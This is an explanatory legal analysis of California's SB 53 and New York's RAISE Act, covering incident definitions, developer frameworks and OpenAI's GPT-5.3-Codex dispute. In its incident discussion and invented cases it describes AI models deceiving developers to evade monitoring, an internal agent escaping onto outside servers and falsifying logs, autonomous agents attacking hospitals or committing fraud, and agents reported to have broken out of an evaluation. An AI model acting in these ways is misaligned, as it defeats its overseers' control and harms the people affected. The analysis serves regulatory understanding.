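# Who Interprets Frontier AI Framework Obligations Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

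## What do SB 53 and the RAISE Act require, and what counts as interpreting them?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) regulate the safety of the most powerful AI models. Each requires the largest developers of those models to publish a document explaining how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, and to do what it describes. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

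Neither legislature wrote the safety standards itself. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told lawmakers in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. A developer must explain whether and how it deals with catastrophic risk. Much therefore depends on what the statutory words mean and who may interpret them.

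### How the laws reached their present form

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have regulated frontier models more fully than SB 53 does, and asked a group of experts to propose an alternative. The group reported in June 2025, and SB 53 was meant to carry out its recommendations. Lawmakers then narrowed the bill to meet opponents' objections. According to the committee's analysis, they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025. The law firm DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States (*California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025).

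New York enacted the RAISE Act twice. The legislature passed the first version in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 with a memorandum objecting that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). According to the law firm Davis Polk, she approved it on the condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments bringing the Act closer to California's law. Hochul signed those amendments on March 27, 2026. The amending bill repealed all of the earlier Article 44-B of the General Business Law and replaced it with a new article (New York State Senate, 2026).

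Many summaries still in circulation describe the 2025 RAISE bill and are a poor guide to the law that developers will face. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the computing and revenue thresholds among the amendment's additions. The section numbering also changed: Section 1422 dealt with violations in the 2025 bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, but now contains the reporting duties.

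### Who has to comply

SB 53 and the RAISE Act use the same figures to determine which models and developers they cover. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. It becomes a "frontier model" when its training, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, uses more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

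Only large frontier developers, those above the revenue line, must have a safety framework or send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report on each model and tell the state about serious incidents, but under both statutes only large frontier developers face civil penalties for breaking these duties.

New York's RAISE Act adds its own limits. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts the research computing consortium Empire AI and academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities.

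Neither statute names a company. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that New York's announcement of its registration portal in November 2026 named none either. Each developer must initially decide for itself whether it exceeds the thresholds. New York will publish a list of the large developers that have registered, but SB 53 does not provide for one.

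### What they have to do

Developers' central duty is to write, publish, implement and comply with a **frontier AI framework**, which documents their protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk. Both laws define that risk roughly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in specified ways, to mass casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds a developer uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could be dangerous, the mitigations it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and the risks of using a model inside the company.

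The enacted text of SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while the RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. New York's wording looks somewhat stricter, though the statute does not specify how much detail is enough.

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

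Any frontier developer must publish a **transparency report** before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give basic facts such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can include all this in the system card or model card that developers commonly publish with a new model.

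Developers of either size must also report any **critical safety incident**, which means one of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorization, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

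Only the last of these can occur without anyone or anything coming to harm.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. New York gives them 72 hours, starting when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. A developer that is still investigating may therefore already be late in New York. In both states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police.

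Large developers must also send the state **summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use** of their models, by default every three months. A California developer may set another reasonable schedule by writing to the state. In New York, the state office must agree to any other schedule, according to the section printed in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026). These summaries, like the incident reports, are exempt from public records law.

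Finally, no frontier developer may make a **materially false or misleading statement** about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about its compliance with its framework. Both laws excuse statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

Each law also imposes duties that the other does not. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks when they report dangers or violations, including to the attorney general. The RAISE Act bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement that identifies the company, its major owners and its contacts. It also requires registered developers to share the cost of administering the law.

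### Which body does what

In California, the work falls to three existing bodies: the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the Department of Technology and the attorney general. New York has given most of it to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's banking and insurance regulator. This office appears in the statute only as "the office", but the state has since named it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT).

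| Function | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Receives incident reports and internal-use summaries | Cal OES | DIGIT |
| Makes rules | Cal OES, only to designate federal incident-reporting standards that developers may follow instead | DIGIT, to implement the Act as needed |
| Recommends changes to the law | Department of Technology, yearly, with the first report due by January 1, 2027; limited to the definitions that set coverage | DIGIT, yearly from January 1, 2028; any part of the Act |
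| Sues for penalties | Attorney general only | Attorney general |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Other penalties | None for the duties above | DIGIT may levy $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, after notice and a hearing |

In both states, the attorney general can seek penalties on the same four grounds: a missing or deficient document, a false statement, an unreported incident, and a developer's failure to comply with its own framework. Members of the public cannot sue over these duties. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, six weeks before the Act takes effect (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

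### Five acts that people call interpretation

All of these bodies, and the developers, have to form a view of what the statutes mean to do their jobs. These views have very different legal force, though people tend to call all of them "interpretations".

For example, both laws require a developer to publish and justify a "material" modification to its framework within 30 days, but neither defines "material". Suppose a framework commits a developer to testing its models for dangerous biological knowledge every three months, and the developer changes this to every six months. Unless that change is material, neither law sets a deadline or requires the developer to justify the change.

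**A developer defines "material" in its own framework.** The company might write that a change is material only if it removes a safeguard altogether, and conclude that a slower testing schedule does not count. Its definition binds the company to some extent, because both laws require a large developer to comply with its own framework and provide for penalties if it does not. The definition does not bind other developers, the attorney general or a court. The duty to publish material modifications comes from the statute, so a developer could apply its own definition faithfully and still be in breach if a court reads "material" more broadly.

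**An agency adopts a regulation.** If the legislature has delegated the power to it, an agency could provide, after public notice and comment, that any reduction in the frequency of safety testing is a material modification. A regulation has the force of law, so every covered developer would have to follow it, even those that had written something different in their frameworks. Courts would also have to apply it unless they found it unlawful, for example because the agency had exceeded its delegated power.

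**An agency publishes guidance.** The same sentence could appear in a list of frequently asked questions. Developers would then know what the agency expected, and a cautious company would probably publish its edit. But guidance does not itself bind developers or courts, so a company that thought the agency was wrong could act on its own reading and defend it later. An agency can also receive reports for years without issuing any guidance. Cal OES's reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, quotes the provision on internal-use summaries and links to the full bill, but does not explain any of the law's terms.

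**An enforcer takes a position in a lawsuit.** The attorney general might sue the company for failing to publish its edit, and argue that halving the number of tests is plainly material. This is one side's claim about the law. The company can contest it, and it binds nobody unless a court accepts it, although the two sides may bind themselves by settling. The claim can still change behavior well before any ruling, since other developers will read the complaint and may want to avoid a similar suit. They now have some reason to watch for such complaints. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

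**A court decides a case.** If the dispute over the testing schedule went to judgment, the court would have to decide whether the edit was material. Its decision would bind the company and the attorney general. A trial court's reading generally binds no one else, but an appellate court's can bind lower courts in the same state and so settle the point for other developers. A California ruling would not bind a New York court, though a judge there might well find it persuasive because the two laws' material modification clauses are the same.

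The table also includes recommendations, which are requests for the legislature to change the law, not interpretations of it. When the Department of Technology or DIGIT proposes a new definition, the existing words keep their meaning until the legislature acts.

Therefore, only a regulation or a court decision can provide an authoritative reading, meaning one that developers must follow or that courts must accept unless it is unlawful. The other acts may have more influence from day to day, particularly while there are no regulations or rulings. The two states impose very similar duties, but depending on which of the five acts each law provides for, the same edit to the same framework could be clearly material in New York and open to argument in California.

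## How much does the legal definition of "catastrophic risk" leave open?

The term "catastrophic risk" sets the scope of most duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and the definition of a critical safety incident also relies on it.

California's definition is in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code. In the text that AGORA reproduces, it has four elements:

- There is a "foreseeable and material risk".
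- The risk is that a developer's work with a frontier model, which includes merely storing it, will "materially contribute" to a very large harm.
- That harm consists of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property.
- The harm arises from "a single incident" in which the model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime on its own, or evades control.

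The definition has three exclusions. Under a separate section, a fall in the value of equity, such as a company's shares, does not count as property damage.

New York's amending bill, printed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents word for word, apart from numbering and the spelling out of figures. Section 1423 repeats the equity rule. A law firm's comparison, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, also finds that the two laws share one definition of catastrophic risk. New York adds a clause preserving a large developer's right to argue that some other person or factor was responsible for a harm. SB 53 has no such clause, but nothing in it prevents a developer from making the same argument.

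### The risk and the size of the harm

**"Foreseeable and material"** excludes remote possibilities, but neither law specifies how probable a risk must be or whose foresight counts. Suppose a developer estimates a 1% chance that its model will contribute to an attack that kills 1,000 people, and a 0.01% chance that it will contribute to one that kills a million. The smaller attack is 100 times as likely, but the larger one has ten times the expected death toll (100 deaths versus 10). A developer that judges materiality by probability alone might assess only the smaller attack, while one that also considers severity would probably start with the larger.

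**"Materially contribute"** requires less than causing the harm alone, so a human attacker's involvement does not take a case outside the definition. The definition leaves open how large the contribution must be. A court might ask whether the harm would have happened without the model, or whether the model made it substantially easier or worse. These tests would give different answers if a skilled attacker would have succeeded without the model, but the model cut the work from two years to two months.

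The **casualty threshold** is death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The natural reading adds deaths and serious injuries together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would be enough. Neither law defines "serious injury". Elsewhere, both use "bodily injury" for certain reportable incidents and "serious physical injury" for the duty to warn authorities within 24 hours. Someone who wanted psychological injury to count could point out that lawmakers included "physical" in the warning duty but not in the definition of catastrophic risk.

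That argument would rarely matter, because the harm must also come from one of the listed kinds of model conduct. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), which tests a set of reporting criteria on ten AI incidents, cites OpenAI figures showing that around 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users have risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Any harm from their ordinary conversations with the chatbot would not qualify, however serious, because such conversation is not on the list.

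**Property** can be "tangible or intangible", so destroyed data may count as well as destroyed buildings. The equity rule excludes a fall in a hacked company's share price. Other economic losses are harder to classify. If an attack destroys $700 million of equipment and costs its victims $500 million in lost sales, it passes the threshold only if the lost sales count as damage to property.

A July 2025 draft of SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed, covered damage to "rights in money or property", but the final text omits "money". A developer could infer that lawmakers meant to exclude purely financial losses. That inference is more plausible for lost sales than for stolen money, where it goes too far because the definition lists theft and extortion among the model's possible crimes, and those crimes usually target money.

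### How many events make "a single incident"?

The single-incident requirement may decide more cases than either numerical threshold. It prevents anyone from adding up unrelated harms, but neither law explains what makes several events one incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the field's unsolved problems. It asks when an AI incident begins and ends, whether repeated failures are one incident or many, and how to count harm spread across many deployments of the same model.

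Gomez and colleagues point out that SB 53 has no rule for aggregating related events. They contrast it with the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires financial firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause. A similar rule for AI could treat a thousand small failures of one safeguard as one large failure.

California's July draft came closer to that with the phrase "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but lawmakers later deleted everything after "incident". A developer would argue that a series of linked acts therefore no longer suffices. The committee's September analysis lists the narrowing of various definitions among the changes made for opponents, but does not explain this deletion. Against the developer's reading, section 5 of SB 53 requires the act to be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", and an incident can have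 many victims without being a "scheme". The developer's argument is weaker in New York because lawmakers there adopted California's final wording.

### What the model must do

The definition covers "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It does not cover conventional explosives. "Expert-level" might describe the quality of the advice or the result a user can achieve with it. For example, a model may help a novice achieve an expert's result by guiding them through textbook material that an expert already knows.

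The definition also covers a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, but only where the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The July draft was broader, including models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" and requiring only "limited human intervention" for the other crimes. The final wording excludes attacks in which a hacker closely directs the model. It is less clear whether it covers a case where a criminal chooses the target, starts an agent and checks on it once a day. The laws also don't specify whose oversight counts, or whether a developer's monitoring software would qualify if it recorded an attack but nobody read the log.

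To decide whether a model's conduct counts as one of the listed crimes, a reader must also imagine that a human did the same thing. Murder and theft depend on a person's state of mind as well as their acts, and the laws give no method for deciding what the imagined human knew or intended.

Finally, the definition covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Evading either one is enough, but the laws do not define control or set a minimum duration for the evasion.

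The exclusions then remove some risks that would otherwise qualify:

- **Public information.** The risk does not count if it comes from information that the public can already find in "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. How similar the form must be is open.
- **Federal activity.** Lawful activity of the federal government does not count. A federal agency's own use of a model clearly benefits from this exclusion, while a contractor's use is harder to place.
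- **Other software.** Harm from a model combined with other software does not count if the model did not materially contribute. This seems to add little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The four categories of reportable incident require different amounts of harm.

| Incident | Harm required | Main question left open |
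|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, or alteration or theft of, model weights | Death or any bodily injury | How to trace an injury to the weights |
| Materialized catastrophic risk | "Harm", with no stated minimum | Whether the harm must exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control | Death or any bodily injury | What counts as losing control |
| Deception of the developer | None | What demonstrates "materially increased" catastrophic risk |

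For stolen weights and loss of control, one minor injury is enough to make an incident reportable, but that injury may be difficult to establish. A developer may know that its weights were stolen but, as Gomez and colleagues observe, be unable to see what harm follows outside its own systems. The July draft avoided this problem by making the theft itself reportable. Lawmakers then limited some categories to events that "actually result in harm", in the words of the September analysis.

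The deception category exempts behavior in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If a model deceives its developer during a test of its hacking skills, the deception might still be reportable because the test had another purpose. This bears on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation. The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", but the laws do not specify the baseline, which could be the previous model or the developer's own last assessment of the same model.

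The developer has to take a position on these questions first. Both states require the reporting form to include the reasons an incident qualifies. A developer that is unsure can file early and amend its report when it learns more.

### Must a "materialized" risk cause a catastrophe?

The second category in the table covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". This could mean either of two things.

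On a **threshold reading**, the harm itself must exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to harm on that scale, and a risk normally materializes when the feared event happens. This reading explains why lawmakers wrote separate categories for stolen weights and loss of control, where one injury is enough. If any harm from dangerous model conduct qualified, the loss-of-control category would add much less.

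On an **any-harm reading**, the risk materializes when the model does the dangerous thing, even if luck or a quick response limits the damage. If a model helped someone release a biological weapon that could have killed thousands, but only eight people fell ill, their illnesses would be the "harm". This reading gives the words "harm resulting from" a purpose, whereas the threshold reading makes them almost redundant because the materialized risk already consists of mass harm. The any-harm reading also fits the legislative findings, which describe incident reports as a way to inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks", since authorities would seldom learn of an emerging risk from a report due only after the fifty-first casualty.

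Summaries of the laws tend to pass over this choice. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an explainer on an online forum, shortens the category to "a materialization of catastrophic risks". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the RAISE Act as defining "catastrophic harm" when discussing a benchmark for "severe harm". The Act instead defines a risk, which can exist without any harm occurring.

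The threshold reading is probably more natural, but it would weaken the reporting system considerably. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A cautious developer would use the any-harm reading to decide what to report, since a large developer that wrongly fails to report risks a penalty.

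### The whistleblower chapter's different definitions

SB 53 defines both terms again in the Labor Code chapter that protects employees who report dangers. The text in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* differs from the main definitions in two important ways.

The Labor Code refers to a "foundation model" wherever the main definitions refer to a "frontier model". An employee of a frontier developer may therefore be protected when warning about a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even though the developer's framework does not have to cover that model.

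The Labor Code also treats stolen weights as a critical safety incident even if the theft leads only to property damage. But the chapter uses that term only to identify which employees it protects, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. The broader wording may help a security engineer who guards against such thefts, but it does not require the company to report them.

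The two versions are easy to confuse. When Gomez and colleagues discuss what developers must report, they cite the Labor Code version, which includes property damage. The difference may help a court interpret the reporting duty. Lawmakers included property damage in one definition and left it out of another in the same act, which suggests the omission was deliberate.

### Four invented cases

In one hypothetical case, an AI agent acting without human supervision attacks 40 hospitals and shuts down their computers. Over the next three weeks, 60 patients die because treatment comes too late.

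The developer's best argument is that the agent carried out 40 separate intrusions, averaging 1.5 deaths each. The developer could also dispute individual deaths, since the patients were already ill. If it succeeded for ten, and there were no serious injuries to add, the total would be 50, one short of the threshold.

The better reading is that a campaign by one agent is a single incident. The harm must "arise from" the incident, so deaths that come later could count. The case for coverage would be strongest if the agent had brought down all 40 hospitals through one shared supplier, and weaker if it had broken into them one by one over several months.

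The timing of the report is harder to determine. If the deaths came at an even rate, the fifty-first would occur on day 18, and on the threshold reading the risk would materialize only then. A developer that recognized this immediately would have until day 33 to report in California and until day 21 in New York. The 24-hour duty to warn authorities of imminent danger would not arise sooner under this category, because it also requires a critical safety incident. On the any-harm reading, these duties could begin with the first death. They could also begin then if the agent had escaped its operator's control, since the loss-of-control category requires only one injury.

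An AI agent, with no human directing it, defrauds 12,000 people of $100,000 each, for a total of $1.2 billion. If a human had done this, it would be theft by false pretense.

The developer would argue that each victim received a different message and made a separate payment, so there were 12,000 incidents. It could add that California lawmakers deleted "scheme, or course of conduct", a phrase that would have covered a long-running fraud. An attorney general could answer that one agent carried out every fraud under one instruction. Hardly any individual theft is worth $1 billion, so theft would almost never meet the property threshold if each victim were counted separately.

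The developer probably has the better argument in California, but the question is closer in New York. Even if the frauds are one incident, someone must decide whether to subtract recovered money. If banks recovered $250 million, the net loss would be $950 million, which is below the threshold.

In a hypothetical case, a model gives a user 20 pieces of advice on making a chemical weapon. Sixteen appear in published papers, but the other four, on correcting failures in the process, do not. The user releases the weapon and seriously injures 70 people.

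The developer would argue that the public information exclusion covers 16 of the pieces and that the other four made little difference. An attorney general would reply that the exclusion does not cover the four, and that the model materially contributed if the user could not have succeeded without them. The attorney general might also argue that the 16 were not public in "substantially similar form", because the user would have had to find them in scattered papers and put them in order. This argument is weaker, because almost every model answer reorganizes existing material, so the exclusion would rarely apply if the argument were accepted.

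The outcome should therefore depend on the four unpublished pieces. If all 20 had appeared in one public manual, the developer would probably win. Showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same advice would not help the developer, because the public source must be something other than a foundation model. Developers face the same question well before any attack, when they set the capability thresholds in their frameworks.

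**Escape.** A company's internal agent escapes onto outside servers and does $2 million of damage before engineers stop it. It injures nobody.

The developer has a strong argument that it need not report the incident as a loss of control, because that category requires death or bodily injury. The July draft would have covered financial damage, but lawmakers removed that language. The $2 million of damage is only 0.2% of the $1 billion threshold, so under the threshold reading, no catastrophic risk has materialized. Under the any-harm reading, an attorney general could respond that one has, because evading control is one of the listed kinds of conduct and $2 million of damage is harm.

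The attorney general would have the best case under the deception category. If the agent falsified its logs to get past the developer's monitoring, and the escape showed that the agent could do much greater damage, the developer would have to report the escape. If the agent merely used a network connection that someone had left open, there might be no deception, and the developer could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report. The developer's framework would still have to address the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use. The state might learn of the escape from the developer's next quarterly summary, if the developer had assessed that risk and chose to mention the escape.

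## How much of the law's meaning do developers write themselves?

The statutes define which dangers a framework must address, but the developer decides most of what it will do about them. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act penalize a large developer for breaking its own framework, so the promises it writes there become legal duties.

Suppose two developers test their new models on the same 100 hacking tasks. In its framework, Developer A commits to restricting internal use of any model that solves at least 50, while Developer B sets the threshold at 90. Both models solve 70, and neither company restricts internal use. Only Developer A has broken its framework, and it could owe up to $1 million.

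### The ten matters

Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code lists ten matters that every framework must cover. For most of them, it names a subject and leaves the substance to the developer.

| Matter | What the developer decides |
|---|---|
| 1. National, international and industry standards | Which ones to adopt, and how fully |
| 2. Capability thresholds | Where to set them and how to test for them |
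| 3. Mitigations | Which safeguards follow from the test results |
| 4. Decisions to release a model or use it extensively inside the company | Who reviews the evidence, and what would stop the decision |
| 5. Outside assessors | When to use them, and for what |
| 6. Updates to the framework | What triggers an update, and when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report |
| 7. Security of unreleased model weights | Which security practices to follow |
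| 8. Critical safety incidents | How to find them and respond |
| 9. Internal governance | Who makes sure that the company follows its own processes |
| 10. Risks from internal use | How to assess and manage them, including the risk that a model gets around oversight |

The legislature defined "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "frontier model", so a developer cannot reduce its duties by defining those terms more narrowly. Developers have much more room to decide when a modified model needs a new transparency report. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a "substantially modified" model, and its framework must describe how it decides that a model is "substantially modified enough" to need one. That comes close to letting each company define a statutory term. The clause on "material modification" of the framework itself has no similar requirement.

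Thresholds probably matter most in practice, because the mitigations in the third row depend on them. Developers were already writing them before SB 53. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It identifies capability thresholds as a common element. The companies also borrow from each other. For example, OpenAI credits Meta's framework with informing its criteria for which capabilities to track. Each company is still answerable only for its own policy, even if it looks similar to the others.

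### Can a vague framework comply?

SB 53's penalty provision, section 22757.15, applies to a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document". A framework that skipped one of the ten matters would clearly not comply, but it is harder to say whether one that mentions all ten but commits the company to very little would.

For example, OpenAI's current framework says that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". OpenAI could comply with that sentence without consulting anyone. It could defend the wording on the grounds that SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the use of outside assessors, and deciding case by case is an approach. An attorney general could respond that describing "how" means giving some explanation of what the decision depends on, and that "may" doesn't explain this.

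The company's argument is fairly good for most of the ten matters but weaker for thresholds. The statute refers to "defining and assessing" them, and an earlier analysis by the California Assembly privacy committee describes amendments that required developers to include them. A framework that promised "appropriate thresholds" without stating any would lack what lawmakers had added. But nothing requires the thresholds to be numbers.

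California has not said how much detail it expects in a framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues) lists this among the early implementation choices that will shape the state's management of AI risk for years. A vague framework is riskier in New York, where the statute requires a description "in detail".

### Two OpenAI frameworks beside the statute

OpenAI has published two largely overlapping documents that show how much a company's own definition of danger can differ from the legal one. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is OpenAI's own safety policy, and its April 2025 version predates SB 53. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, states that it is OpenAI's frontier AI framework under SB 53. It is also a public summary of the framework that OpenAI maintains under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

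| | SB 53 | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | Death or serious injury of more than 50 | Death or "grave injury" of "thousands" | "greater than 50 fatalities" |
| Economic harm | More than $1 billion in lost or damaged property | "hundreds of billions of dollars" | "$1 billion of property damages or losses" |
| Must the harm come from one incident? | Yes | No such limit | Yes, for the figures above |
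| Cybersecurity thresholds | Left to the developer | High and Critical | Tiers 1, 2 and 3 |
| Response to the highest cybersecurity threshold | Left to the developer | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No specific response |

A cyberattack that killed 500 people would be ten times over SB 53's casualty threshold but still fall short of "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework says that OpenAI set a high bar to focus attention on the worst harms, and that its safety work also covers many smaller ones. The high bar is defensible as company policy, but it would be open to challenge if this were OpenAI's only framework under SB 53. The law requires thresholds for identifying models that could pose a catastrophic risk as the statute defines it, and a test that picks out only models able to kill thousands might miss one able to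 kill 60.

The Frontier Governance Framework mostly closes that gap by adopting the statutory figures, but it counts only "fatalities", while the statute also counts serious injuries. An attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 200 would exceed the legal threshold but not the company's. The difference may have no legal effect, because OpenAI introduces its figures with the word "including" and says elsewhere that the document covers catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them. It could still mislead an employee who relied on the shorter definition.

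In other respects, OpenAI promises more than SB 53 requires. Its Frontier Governance Framework covers "harmful manipulation", such as interference in elections, which is not one of the harms in SB 53. If OpenAI broke a promise about manipulation, the attorney general might claim that it failed to comply with its framework. OpenAI could reply that SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk, so the part on manipulation falls under its European obligations.

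The casualty figures probably influence daily decisions less than the descriptions of capability do. For cybersecurity, a model reaches High in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Tier 2 in its Frontier Governance Framework, if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The top level, worded almost identically in both documents, is a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. OpenAI writes these thresholds, chooses the tests and, under both documents, uses its own "holistic judgment" to decide whether the scores show that a model has reached one.

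### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore the law. The two sides disagreed about what the framework meant.

The model was GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes software and can work through long tasks on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on February 5, reports that the model succeeded in 80% of a set of simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for the previous Codex model. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but it could not rule this out, so it treated a model as High in that category for the first time.

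The Preparedness Framework sets out the consequences of a High rating in a table. The safeguards column includes, among other requirements, protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means that the model itself, rather than a malicious user, causes harm. The safeguards column does not mention how autonomous the model must be. Autonomy appears in the neighboring column, which describes the risk that a model able to bypass OpenAI's technical controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. Long-range autonomy means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

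The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that a High rating required, which OpenAI disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53 and that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, and that its tests and internal experts had not found such autonomy in the model.

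OpenAI had anticipated the problem in a note in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" that its wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that every High model needed these safeguards before internal deployment. It gave the "intended meaning" and promised to make it more explicit in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, responded that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

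OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework's text, which describes the safeguards as "risk-specific" and says the company selects them by working out how a risk could arise. If the risk arises only when a model is both skilled at hacking and highly autonomous, it makes sense to require the safeguard only then.

However, the Midas Project's reading is closer to the words of the requirement, and another part of the framework supports it. The framework lists arguments that OpenAI might use to show that it has adequate protection against a misaligned model, and the first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". This suggests that OpenAI would have to show low autonomy in a safeguards report, which its Safety Advisory Group would then review, and could not use low autonomy as a reason to skip the report. A further passage does not clearly support either side. It requires a misalignment report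 if a model is High in any tracked category, but it appears in the row for long-range autonomy, so a reader could take it to assume that the model has that ability too.

The facts were also in dispute. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project argued that the company could not show that the model lacked this ability, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the world in benchmarks of autonomous work. The card also says the hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". OpenAI assumed that the model had High hacking ability because it could not rule this out, but it did not assume long-range autonomy, even though it could not reliably measure it.

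The interpretation mattered in practice because OpenAI was monitoring its employees' use of the model only after the fact, and the system card says such monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. If the Midas Project read the framework correctly, OpenAI's own account of its monitoring would be useful evidence against the company.

An attorney general would also have needed to show that the Preparedness Framework was binding under SB 53 in February, three months before OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI did not dispute that it was binding in the replies that Nolan reports. Disputing it would have been awkward, because the law already required OpenAI to have a framework and the company would have had to name another document that qualified.

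### What followed

The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No court has ruled on what OpenAI's wording meant.

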